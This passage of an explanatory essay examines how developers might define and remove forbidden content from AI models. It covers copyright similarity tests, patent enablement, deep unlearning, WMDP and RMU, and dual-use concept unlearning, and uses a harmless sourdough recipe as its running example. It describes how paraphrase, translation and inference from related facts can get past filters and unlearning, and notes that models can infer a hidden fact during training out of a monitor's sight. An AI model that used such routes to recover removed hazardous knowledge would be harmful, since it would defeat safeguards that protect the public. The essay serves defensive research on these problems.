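A model can infringe copyright without repeating any training example, so memorization is not necessary for infringement either. Image generators can draw a recognizable Super Mario in a pose that no training picture shows, and language models can retell a protected story in new words. Haviv and colleagues therefore propose judging a model's outputs, partly by asking whether the model would have produced similar ones without access to the original.

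Their second argument is convincing, and the *Game of Thrones* scenes show how a word-for-word test can miss this kind of similarity. Their first argument is weaker in extreme cases. The opening words of *Harry Potter* contain almost nothing of the rest of the book, and a song title contains little of the lyrics, so most of the text must have come from the model. The argument is stronger when a passage appears only after an 800-token prompt. Extraction experiments can't settle whether information in that form is legally a copy.

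A developer who wants to block dangerous text can leave that question to the courts, but still needs to consider what the user supplies. A model that gives a procedure when prompted with only the procedure's title adds more than a model that must first be given most of the steps. But even a small addition can matter. For example, any baker could type "Cover it and let it rest for", and the model's next five words would complete the recipe.

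### Translations, wrong numbers and dangerous strings

In Polish, the key sentence might read "Przykryj ciasto i odstaw na 16 godzin w temperaturze 12 °C". It is just as useful to a Polish baker, but its ROUGE-L score against the English is 0.26. The two sentences share "16", "12" and "°C", which are the whole secret, but ROUGE-L gives these no more weight than "it" or "and". A developer could translate every answer into English before comparing it. But a translation rarely reproduces the original wording, so the developer would also have to accept looser matches or compare meanings.

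Changing 12 °C to 32 °C causes the opposite error. Sixteen hours at 32 °C would ruin the dough, yet this version scores higher on all three overlap measures than the working version with "leave it to rest". It differs from the original by one word, while the working version differs by two. A filter that blocks sentences within one word of the original would therefore block the ruinous version and let the working one through. A wider limit would block both.

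The same weakness can mislead someone testing whether unlearning worked. If a model has lost the temperature but still produces the rest of the sentence, it scores 0.92 on ROUGE-L. The tester might record a failure even though the important detail is gone.

For some content, such as passwords and certain genetic sequences, the string itself is the hazard. A password is an extreme case of merger between idea and expression, because a paraphrase won't open the account. A filter should still catch the password if the model changes the spacing or line breaks, spells it out, or splits it between two answers.

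A filter that forbids an exact string doesn't have to store that string in readable form. It can store a hash, which is a fingerprint calculated from the string, and compare it with the hashes of equally long stretches of each answer. Someone who obtained the filter could not easily recover a long, random password from its hash. This method catches only exact copies, because changing one character produces a completely different hash.

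### When to ban the exact text

An exact-text ban is the right choice when the harm depends on particular words or characters, as with a password or a news report that a chatbot recites. Copyright gives factual writing only limited protection, so a ban on near-copies closely matches what a news publisher can claim. For a novel, the same ban is a minimum, since the author may also object to a close retelling.

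A developer who wants to keep people from making the sourdough loaf needs a unit wider than the exact text. Blocking the exact text can still be an easy addition, but the developer has to choose a minimum match length. A three-word minimum would block instructions to boil potatoes "for 25 minutes", while a 50-word minimum would let through the 12-word sentence that contains the secret.

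## Paraphrases and equivalent procedures

A developer who wants a unit wider than the exact text could choose every text with the same meaning as the recipe, or every procedure that makes the same loaf. These two units are easy to confuse.

Two texts have the same meaning if anyone who understands both would agree that they give the same instructions. Two procedures have the same function if they achieve the same result, even by different steps. The Fahrenheit version of the resting step ("Keep the covered dough at about 54 °F until sixteen hours have passed") has the same meaning and the same function as the original, as most good paraphrases do.

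Suppose, however, that a baker halves the starter to 25 g, rests the dough at 16 °C instead of 12 °C, and gets a loaf indistinguishable from the original. The new recipe has the same function, but its instructions are different, so it isn't a paraphrase and a ban on paraphrases would not block it.

A rewritten set of instructions can also keep its meaning but become unusable for some readers. Professional bakers often give each ingredient as a percentage of the flour's weight, so one might write "flour 100, water 70, starter 10, salt 2; 16 h at 12 °C" and add similar shorthand for the other steps. A beginner probably could not bake from this note, though a colleague could, even though it means the same as the full recipe.

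A ban based on function has to specify the forbidden result, because how broadly that result is defined determines how many procedures count as equivalent. Thousands of procedures produce sourdough, but only a few produce a particular loaf. The developer also has to know what a procedure produces, which its wording may not reveal.

### Derivation similarity

*Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) proposes a measure of copying that still works after someone translates or rearranges a text. The measure compares how hard it is to produce the later work with and without access to the original.

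Let x be the original work and y the alleged copy. The background, bg, contains the unprotected parts of x, the unprotected parts of y, and any other relevant works. Now imagine a computer program M that uses the background to write y. Its cost is

cost of M = |M| + ⌈log₂ t⌉

Here |M| is the length of the program in bits, t is the number of steps it takes to run, and the brackets mean rounding up. LK(y given bg) is the lowest cost of any program that produces y, or something close enough to count as y, from the background. The measure, called derivation similarity, is

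DerSim(x, y given bg) = LK(y given bg) − LK(y given bg and x)

The score is zero if having x makes y no easier to produce. It is highest when y is an exact copy of x, because a program that has x then needs to do almost nothing. Scheffler and colleagues leave courts to decide how high the score must be for infringement.

No algorithm can find the most efficient program in every case. In practice, the plaintiff would submit the most efficient program it can find that uses x, and the defendant would submit the most efficient one it can find that does not. The court would then only have to check the two programs and calculate the difference in the resources they use.

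The telephone directories in *Feist* score close to zero. Rural's listings were facts in alphabetical order, so nearly the whole directory belongs in the background, which both programs are given. Each program still has to specify which listings go into Feist's larger directory, and Rural's copyright-protected material, if there was any, does not help with that.

The score depends on putting the listings in the background. If they were left out, the defendant's program would have to contain them. Seven random digits take about 23 bits, so the telephone numbers in the 1,309 identical listings would add roughly 30,000 bits to the score. A court therefore has to decide whether the listings deserve protection before the formula is applied, as Scheffler and colleagues say.

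The scoring needs no special provision for copyright's merger doctrine. If there are only eight reasonable ways to word a sweepstakes rule, a program can list all eight and use three bits to pick one, so even a word-for-word copy gets a very low score.

Scheffler and colleagues applied their framework to six decided cases, including *Baker*, *Feist* and *Altai*, and its result matched the court's decision every time. But they chose the backgrounds already knowing how the cases were decided, which weakens this support for the framework. The defendant also won all six cases, so the exercise does not test whether the measure gives a high score when a court finds infringement.

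### The recipe in bits

A small calculation for the bread recipe shows how the background changes the result. A bit is one choice between two equally likely options. Suppose the dough could plausibly rest for any of 64 lengths of time, at any of 32 temperatures. Stating the time then takes 6 bits and the temperature 5, so the secret takes 11 bits. For the other words, Scheffler and colleagues cite Claude Shannon's estimate of about 11.8 bits per English word. The original sentence, "Cover it and let it rest for 16 hours at 12 °C", has ten words besides the two numbers, so those words take about 118 bits.

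To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that copying supplied material and converting units do not affect the scores, that running times are equal, and that the original wording does not help in writing the Fahrenheit version. The table gives the scores of three answers with three different backgrounds.

| Answer | Background includes the facts | Background includes neither facts nor wording | Background includes the wording, with the numbers left blank |
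|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 118 | 129 | 11 |
| Fahrenheit paraphrase | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Exact copy, but with 32 °C | 118 | 124 | 6 |

A copyright court would use the first background, because copyright does not protect facts. The useful paraphrase then scores zero, while the version that ruins the dough scores 118. Taking the facts out of the background, as in the second column, barely helps, because the wording takes many more bits than the secret. A developer needs the third background, which counts only the secret and not the wording. The two useful answers then tie, and the one that ruins the dough scores lower, though it still gets 6 because it gives the right resting time.

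Someone could try to manipulate the score by adding material to the background. Scheffler and colleagues describe a defendant who splits y into two strings that each look random and asks the court to include both in the background. A very simple program could then rebuild y from them. Scheffler and colleagues rely on the opposing side to object. A developer who scores a model's answers has no opposing side and would have to decide alone whether, for example, a forgotten pamphlet with the resting time belongs in the background.

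A more serious problem with using the measure to judge danger is that a low score does not mean a secret is easy to find. The log₂ t term raises a program's score for the time it spends searching. A program that tried all 2,048 combinations of time and temperature would save the 11 bits needed to state the right one, but its running time would add at least 11. This suits copyright but not dangerous procedures, where the work of finding the right combination often keeps people safe. The two numbers take 11 bits to state whether testing one combination takes a day or a year.

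### Copied plots and characters

Writing two programs for every answer is impractical when researchers want to test thousands of answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CopyBench*, used simpler measures of how often models reuse the plots and characters of published novels. They chose 118 novels covered by CliffsNotes, a series of study guides, and had GPT-4 extract about 20 important events from each guide's summary. They gave the model under test the beginning of a story based on one of these events and told it to write an original story.

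Another model checked which of the listed events appeared in the story. Chen and colleagues recorded event copying if the story included more than five of them, and character copying if it named more than three of the novel's characters who were not in the prompt. They tested literal copying separately by giving the model 200 words from a book and comparing its continuation with the next 50 words. They counted a ROUGE-L score above 0.8 as literal copying.

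All three kinds of copying were more common in the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights than in the one with 8 billion. Literal copying rose from 0.2 to 10.5 percent and character copying from 4.5 to 15.6 percent, while event copying more than doubled from 2.3 percent. The larger model was also much better at answering questions about the books, so copying a plot and discussing it may depend partly on the same knowledge.

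GPT-4 copied less wording than GPT-3.5 but reused more events and characters. Chen and colleagues also tested MemFree decoding, which stops a model from producing short runs of words found in protected books. It reduced literal copying but not the reuse of events and characters. The models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the MemFree result should still hold because a check for matching words cannot detect a retold plot.

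A similar test for the bread recipe could list its steps and count how many appear in an answer. The threshold of five would need to change, because the recipe has about seven steps and an answer that contained only the resting step would fall well below it. The list would also need to include "rest for 16 hours at 12 °C" rather than "let the dough rest", which almost any bread recipe would match.

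### Style and content after unlearning

In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) built a more detailed test based on EU copyright law, which they read as protecting an author's creative choices beyond the exact words. Their system, PSALM, uses a model judge, a language model that scores texts according to written instructions. Six of its evaluators compare writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and fictional worlds. Four others cover possible defenses: parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements.

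Each evaluator divides its subject into smaller questions. For plot, the judge compares features such as the sequence of events, the turning points and the order of narration. It then combines its answers using set weights and picks one of five scores from 0 ("clearly different") to 1 ("near-identical"). Scharrenberg and Sun chose the weights themselves, guided by case law and literary theory.

Researchers trained a small Llama model on about 500 passages from Dutch literature written before 1900, in English and modern Dutch translations. They then used the unlearning method negative preference optimization (NPO) to make it forget roughly 130 of the passages (the forget set). The scores below are for the English passages in that set.

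| Measure | Before training | After training | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording | 0.05 | 1.00 | No exact matches; 0.15 to 0.20 on looser measures |
| Style | 0.18 | 1.00 | About 0.2 to 0.35 |
| Content | 0.21 | 0.99 | About 0.15 to 0.35 |

Unlearning eliminated exact copies, but the judge still rated some answers very similar to the originals, especially in their characters and fictional worlds. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that safeguards against literal copying are not enough.

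The experiment supports this less firmly than the table suggests. After training, the model recited the passages almost word for word, and a recited passage has the same style and plot as the original. The high scores in the middle column therefore do not show that the model learned an author's style separately from the text. The leftover similarity is also hard to interpret, because some of it could have come from the prompts. The researchers gave the original model prompts about general themes, but gave the unlearned model the training questions, which named characters, settings or events from the books.

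### Do model judges agree with people?

Chen and colleagues had people check a sample of their automatic results. They report agreement as an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's matches that were right with the share of real matches it found, and is 1 when both are perfect. The score was 0.96 for characters, which the system found by matching names, and 0.76 for events, which require some interpretation. Scharrenberg and Sun report that scores from AIStorySimilarity, an earlier system for comparing stories, correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.85.

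For PSALM, Scharrenberg and Sun wrote 50 pairs of texts, each with an intended score, and ran the judge on every pair five times. At least 92 percent of each evaluator's scores were within 0.1 of the intended one. The errors were largest for character similarity and pastiche. The test shows that the judge follows its instructions consistently, but not that a court would agree with its scores, which the researchers say legal experts still need to validate.

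*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) goes further in imitating a court by applying abstraction, filtration and comparison to images. One model describes the elements of two pictures, another removes those that copyright does not protect, and three more debate how similar the remaining elements are before a final model gives the score. The system performed about as well as the best existing methods for detecting copied images. But much of the test data consisted of pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and the researchers treated a rating of 4 or more as infringement. The raters may have counted similarities in unprotected elements, which a court would have to ignore.

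Human judgment may be a poor standard. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that courts can no longer rely on ordinary observers, and cites a finding that people could tell AI-generated art from human art only about 58 percent of the time. But someone who can't tell whether a person or an AI made a picture may still see at once that it copies another. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out a more direct problem, that courts apply substantial similarity inconsistently. An automatic version could therefore miss real copying and also block lawful answers.

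For recipes, a judge that rates overall similarity is likely to misjudge the 32 °C version, as ROUGE-L did. Giving the judge a list of the details that matter would work better, but someone who knows how the procedure works has to write it.

### Summaries of novels and news

A summary has less detail than a paraphrase. US judges have reached different results on when an AI-written summary copies expression. Three rulings in 2025 came from the same federal trial court in New York.

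In April, Judge Sidney Stein ruled in the *New York Times* case against Microsoft and OpenAI that summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the articles. In October, he refused to dismiss a claim against OpenAI by George R.R. Martin and other authors. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that he found a reasonable jury could consider ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel because it included the book's setting, plot and characters. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports that he also discussed ChatGPT's outline for an alternative sequel.

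Stein explained the difference in a footnote. The news summaries had repeated unprotected elements such as facts, in a different style and at a different length. A novel's events, by contrast, are the author's invention. The distinction follows from Hand's reasoning in *Nichols*, but under it courts can treat two equally detailed summaries differently depending on whether the events really happened.

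The third ruling, in November, also concerned news, but it favored the publishers. McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, let publishers including Condé Nast and *The Atlantic* pursue their claim that summaries by Cohere, a Canadian AI company, infringed their articles. Cohere argued that its model put the facts into new sentences. McMahon agreed that anyone may republish the facts, but the publishers had submitted 75 examples, of which they said 50 included verbatim copying and the other 25 mixed it with close paraphrase. In one, the model allegedly reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes.

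Cohere also cited an earlier case to argue that copying about 20 percent of an article is generally acceptable. McMahon replied that the court in that case had expressly refused to set such a rule, because a word count cannot determine whether copying infringes. Her decision is compatible with Stein's April ruling, since an answer that repeats most of an article isn't really a summary. Neither judge addressed how closely a news summary may follow the original's structure if all the sentences are new.

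The ruling on novels has attracted more criticism. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* quotes the law professor Matthew Sag calling it an assault on the distinction between idea and expression and warning that it threatens thousands of Wikipedia entries. However, Stein did not decide whether a short summary infringes. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025) quotes him as saying that most of the authors' other examples were "significantly less detailed" and that he did not need to consider them.

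He also left open whether fair use, a defense that permits some copying, protects the summaries. The Martin and Cohere rulings only allowed the claims to proceed. In September 2026, OpenAI asked for judgment without a trial (*Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

A summary of the sourdough recipe resembles a summary of news, so these rulings offer little help to a developer who wants to stop people from making the loaf.

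### Could a skilled reader carry it out?

One test in patent law depends on what readers can do with a text. An inventor must teach the public how the invention works in return for temporary exclusive rights. Section 112 of the US patent statute requires a description clear and complete enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. Courts have added that the person must be able to do so without "undue experimentation", so some trial and error is acceptable.

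In *In re Wands* (1988), a federal appeals court listed eight factors for deciding how much is too much:

- the amount of experimentation needed
- the amount of guidance in the description
- whether it includes working examples
- the nature of the invention
- what people in the field already knew
- how skilled they are
- how predictable the field is
- how broadly the inventor claims rights

The inventors in *Wands* described a medical test that used a particular kind of antibody. Anyone who wanted to make such antibodies had to screen many cell lines to find a suitable one. The court ruled that this screening was not undue experimentation, because people in the field did it routinely.

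Enablement, as a unit of forbidden content, would cover any answer that lets a chosen reader make the loaf with limited experimentation. This handles the cases that the overlap measures could not. It covers the Fahrenheit version and the recipe with half the starter. It doesn't cover the version with 32 °C, unless the baker notices the mistake and can correct it. It covers a single sentence with the time and temperature when the reader is a professional who knows the rest.

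The unit can also cover more than a developer expects. If an answer says only that a longer, cooler rest improves the loaf, a baker might find the right time and temperature by testing 20 batches. Under *Wands*, a court could well consider that much testing routine. The developer would then be banning a hint that contains neither secret number. The developer might prefer a lower limit on testing, such as three batches.

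Enablement applies to one text at a time, but patent law also has a rule for comparing two procedures, the doctrine of equivalents. In *Graver Tank* (1950), the Supreme Court described the usual test, under which a substitute is equivalent if it performs substantially the same function in substantially the same way to get the same result. A developer should drop the requirement that the substitute work in the same way, because the recipe with half the starter may work differently and still give the user the loaf.

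Dropping that requirement creates a problem that also arises in patent law. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), Amgen had described 26 antibodies by their structure but claimed every antibody, potentially millions, that bound to a certain protein and blocked its effect on cholesterol. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the description did not enable others to make the whole class, because finding the rest would take too much trial and error. A developer who bans "any procedure that makes this loaf" also defines a class by what its members do, without being able to list them, so an output filter would have to predict the result of a recipe that nobody has tried.

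### Choosing the reader

The most serious objection to enablement is that it depends on the reader, since the same shorthand note can enable a professional but not a beginner. Patent law avoids this problem by using a hypothetical standard reader, a person of ordinary skill who is presumed to know the relevant earlier work. No real user matches this person exactly, and lawyers often dispute how skilled the person should be.

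Like enablement, derivation similarity depends on the reader, because its background contains whatever the reader can use without getting it from x. Changing either the reader or the background changes what the text has to supply. A measure that ignored the reader would give the same answer for two readers who need different things from the text, and would be wrong about at least one of them.

A developer can respond by specifying the reader in the rule. The rule might cover any answer that would let a home baker with a year's experience and an ordinary kitchen make the loaf within three batches. Other people could then dispute the choice of reader or test an answer against the rule. A developer worried about several groups can name a reader for each and block any answer that enables at least one of them, although the most skilled group will then largely determine how much the model withholds.

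Patent law judges enablement as of the date the inventor applied, but a developer has to base the assumed reader on what users know and can obtain now. A beginner with an AI system can ask what "starter 10" means, send a photograph of the dough and get advice on the next step. An answer too terse for a beginner working alone may be enough for one who can ask follow-up questions, so the developer has to judge the whole conversation.

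Patent examiners normally decide all this without carrying out the instructions. A developer can test a bread recipe by having bakers follow it, but often cannot safely run such a trial for a dangerous procedure. The developer then has to rely on experts, who may disagree about how much a reader could work out alone.

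## Underlying facts

A ban on a fact covers every sentence that states it, in any wording or language. "Paris is the capital of France" and the Polish "Paryż jest stolicą Francji" state the same fact, which researchers often write as a subject, a relation and an object, as in (France, capital, Paris). If the banned facts include the resting step of a sourdough recipe, the ban also covers an answer that gives only that step.

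Removing a fact is difficult because it can follow from other facts. Suppose a model can no longer name the capital of France. If its outputs still include the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that it is in France's capital, anyone can work out that the capital is Paris.

The recipe's resting time has the same weakness. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a model has lost the figure of 16 hours but knows that this dough needs 4 hours at 28 °C and that the time doubles for every 8 degrees the dough cools. The model can then calculate 8 hours at 20 °C and 16 hours at 12 °C. This relationship gives a time for every temperature, so it doesn't reveal that the recipe uses 12 °C. But it reduces the plausible combinations of time and temperature a baker would have to try from 2,048 to 32, one for each temperature.

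### Deep unlearning

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets a stricter goal called deep unlearning. The model must lose the target fact and enough other facts that nobody can deduce the target from the rest.

Let K be the facts the model knows, R a set of logical rules, and U the facts that unlearning removes. The deductive closure, Ω(K, R), contains everything in K and everything that the rules can derive from it, in one step or many. A method deeply unlearns a target k if

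k ∉ Ω(K − U, R)

If the method removes k but leaves it derivable, the unlearning is only superficial.

A minimal deep unlearning set contains just enough facts to achieve this, so keeping any of them would make the target available again. There are often several such sets. To unlearn the resting time, a developer could remove it along with either the 4-hour figure for 28 °C or the doubling rule. The definition treats both sets as equally good, even though the 4-hour figure applies to only one dough and every baker could use the doubling rule.

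Wu and colleagues score a method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model kept. Removing only the resting time would give a recall of one half.

Researchers tested unlearning on 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical details and 48 rules about families. Under one rule, if Camila's husband is Xavier and Wyatt's father is Xavier, then Wyatt is Camila's child. The researchers trained four small models on these facts, then used four unlearning methods to try to remove 55 target facts, one at a time.

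No method reached 80 percent on both measures. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forbidden text less likely, came closest. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, it preserved 77 percent of the other facts when it reached the required recall. It could remove a target fact superficially with little damage, but deep unlearning of one fact could mean removing more than ten. Most of the damage was to related knowledge, since the models retained people's jobs and birthplaces better than their family ties.

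The rule about Camila is not strictly true, because Wyatt could have a different mother. Many real inferences rely on rules with exceptions, and a model may also have low confidence in the facts they start from. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a test that allows for such uncertainty. The test extracts related facts from an unlearned model, takes the model's confidence into account, and uses a second model as an adversary that tries to infer the target.

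### Cutting the routes to a fact

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the damage by removing fewer supporting facts. They used family and other relationships from the Harry Potter books, which were probably in the models' training data. A model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that Arthur is the father of both.

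The method treats facts as links in a network and searches for routes from Ron to Ginny. It then finds a minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every route. Each link's weight is the model's confidence in that fact, so the method tends to delete facts with low confidence. Confidence is a rough substitute for usefulness, since a model may have high confidence in trivia and low confidence in something important.

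The table shows results for unlearning 100 targets with negative preference optimization combined with training on a retain set. The forgetting score measures how much unlearning weakened the known routes to each target, where 1 means it broke them all. The last column gives the share of other facts near the targets for which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Model | Facts removed | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged |
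|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and a minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and a minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% |

The minimum cut clearly improves results on Qwen but leaves many routes open on Gemma. A perfect forgetting score can also be a bad sign. When Wang and colleagues used plain gradient ascent to remove all the supporting facts from Gemma, the forgetting score was 1.00, but the model's scores on nearby facts and on a reasoning test both fell to zero.

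A developer can only cut the routes they have found. Wang and colleagues asked the models about each character and also read their intermediate layers for names missing from the answers. Adding these names raised the number of valid routes found on Gemma from 828 to 1,376, but a search of a reference network built from the books found 2,794. On Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 to 0.73 when they increased the number of targets from 50 to 200, perhaps because the search missed more of the routes to the added targets.

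Even if deep unlearning succeeded completely, it would protect a fact only from people who rely on the model for the supporting facts. Anyone can look up where the Eiffel Tower stands, so deleting its location from a model would make the model worse without hiding the capital of France. Deep unlearning is more useful when the supporting facts are hard to find elsewhere.

### Clues scattered through training data

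Models can also infer a fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied what might happen if a developer deleted every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data but left indirect evidence of it. They replaced the names of five large cities with codes and trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between these cities and others. One document might give the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km, but none identified City 50337 as Paris.

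The trained models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred, giving the correct local food a probability of 57 percent when the wrong options came from neighboring countries. The researchers made the task harder by adding errors to the distances and leaving out every known city within 2,000 km.

The models answered without writing out any reasoning, and the training documents were not in the prompt. GPT-3.5 did worse when it was given up to 200 of the documents in the prompt instead of being trained on them. The models had therefore probably made the connection during training, where a person monitoring their answers would not see it.

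In other experiments, models trained only on individual inputs and outputs could write down the mathematical function that connected them, such as adding 14. They did poorly when the examples came from an unlabeled mixture of two functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks tested on both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) later found that models can also use facts stated in earlier training to make inferences about examples of behavior.

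Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because real hazards would require much more complex inferences. Paris was also easy to infer, since the models already knew where it was and only had to match it to a code. But models have become far better at reasoning since then, so GPT-3.5's failures are little reassurance now. The experiment also used thousands of similar documents about each city, whereas clues to a real secret would be rarer and mixed with irrelevant text.

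For the bread recipe, the equivalent clues would be a thousand bakers' notes on how long their dough took at different temperatures. Deleting every mention of 16 hours at 12 °C would leave the relationship between time and temperature intact.

### Testing dangerous facts without publishing them

Testing whether a model has lost dangerous facts requires asking about them, but publishing the questions and answers would reveal those facts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests proxy knowledge, which is closely related to the dangerous knowledge but less dangerous. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

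The benchmark sorts knowledge into three levels of hazard.

| Level | What it contains | Bread equivalent | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | General knowledge of the field | Yeast makes dough rise | Keep it |
| Yellow | Expert knowledge close to the hazard | How the amount of starter affects a cool rest | Test it and remove it |
| Red | The dangerous knowledge itself | 16 hours at 12 °C | Remove it without publishing it |

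All the questions are at the yellow level, and the experts who wrote them looked for material with one of three connections to the red level:

- A precursor is something a person would need to learn first, such as how to keep a sourdough starter alive.
- A neighbor is a less sensitive topic in the same area, such as chilling brioche dough overnight.
- A component is one part of the whole, such as folding the dough during the first hour.

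At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and others removed questions they considered sensitive. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop. The released set has 3,668 questions, while an early version of the paper reports 4,157. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

The proxy is useful only if a model that loses yellow knowledge also loses red knowledge. To check this, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the proxy works for similar questions, but it doesn't guarantee that removing precursors removes every red fact. A model may have memorized a red fact separately, so it could lose the knowledge of how to keep a starter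 alive and still output "16 hours at 12 °C".

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which they first called CUT. It changes a model's activations, the numbers its intermediate layers calculate as it processes text.

CUT starts by finding a direction that represents ignorance. It records the activations when a prompt tells the model that it is a novice at a subject, then subtracts the activations when a prompt tells it that it is an expert. Call the difference h. Training then minimizes two quantities:

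forget loss = average over hazardous texts of ‖new activations − (old activations + c·h)‖²

retain loss = average over harmless texts of ‖new activations − old activations‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward a novice's, and c sets how far. The retain loss discourages changes to the activations on ordinary text, and α sets its weight. RMU keeps both losses but pushes toward a random direction instead of the novice's activations. The hazardous texts were research papers and code related to the benchmark's topics rather than the benchmark's questions, because the aim was to remove a whole subject using limited examples.

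The historical scores below come from 2023 models and the early version of the paper. MMLU is a general knowledge test that also has four options per question.

| Model (2024 results) | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| After CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| After CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The overall MMLU scores understate the loss in some subjects. Zephyr kept most of its score in college biology and computer science but did much worse in introductory virology and computer security, the green subjects closest to the target. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

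### Facts with safe and dangerous uses

Some of this damage is unavoidable if the same fact has both safe and dangerous uses. Knowing how criminals trick people into revealing passwords helps both thieves and people who train bank staff. Kale and Harris (2026) argue in *ConceptGuard* that in such cases developers should remove a harmful use of a concept instead of the facts behind it. Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples covering 68 concepts, including cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation.

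Kale and Harris trained models on both halves of the pairs, then applied unlearning to the harmful half. An AI judge scored the models' answers to harmful questions for harmfulness and their answers to harmless questions for helpfulness. Kale and Harris call the difference between the two scores contextual separation, and a higher value is better. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
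|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| After SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| After RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Trained on harmless half and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Gradient ascent removed most of the harmful behavior and more than half of the helpfulness. RMU balanced the two better, but it separated harmful from helpful uses only half as much as a model that had never seen the harmful examples. A model trained to refuse harmful requests also separated the two uses better than any unlearning method, although this comparison is not quite fair because that model had never learned the harmful answers.

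The benchmark excludes catastrophic subjects, so it is weak evidence about weapons. Because GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, a method could partly tell them apart by style.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* tries to prevent the collateral damage by restricting weight changes. The method runs harmless ConceptGuard questions through a model and finds the main directions that together account for 95 percent of the variation in its activations. It puts these directions in the columns of a matrix V and multiplies every weight change by P = I − VVᵀ. If an activation h lies entirely along the protected directions, Ph is zero, so the weight change has no effect on it. Training can still use the remaining directions to suppress hazardous text.

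The version that trains the model gave these results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and MMLU.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and it lost even more general knowledge. The paper still reports that all four models kept at least 99.8 percent accuracy on harmless questions. This accuracy is the share of questions a model answered rather than refused, whether or not the answer was right, so it could not reflect Granite's loss of general knowledge.

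### What a multiple-choice answer measures

The method cut the share of harmful ConceptGuard requests that Qwen complied with from 22.5 to 3.9 percent but barely changed its WMDP score. Qwen could still pick the facts out of a list, so someone who tested it only with open questions might wrongly conclude that it had forgotten them.

Multiple-choice tests are useful here because they ask for recognition, which is easier than recall. A model that can't pick the right answer probably can't produce it unprompted either. But scores need a correction for guessing. If a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score with four options is

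score = s + (1 − s)/4

Zephyr's biology score of 65.5 percent would then mean that it knew 54 percent of the answers, and its score of 29.3 percent after CUT would mean that it knew about 6 percent.

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but models can often rule out some of the options. Suppose a question asks whether the dough rests at 12, 25, 60 or 90 °C, and the correct answer is 12. A model that knows only that high heat kills yeast can rule out 60 and 90, then guess correctly half the time. General knowledge has raised its score from 25 to 50 percent without it knowing the secret temperature. Wang and colleagues reduce guessing by adding "Unknown" as an option and by requiring the model to be confident as well as correct.

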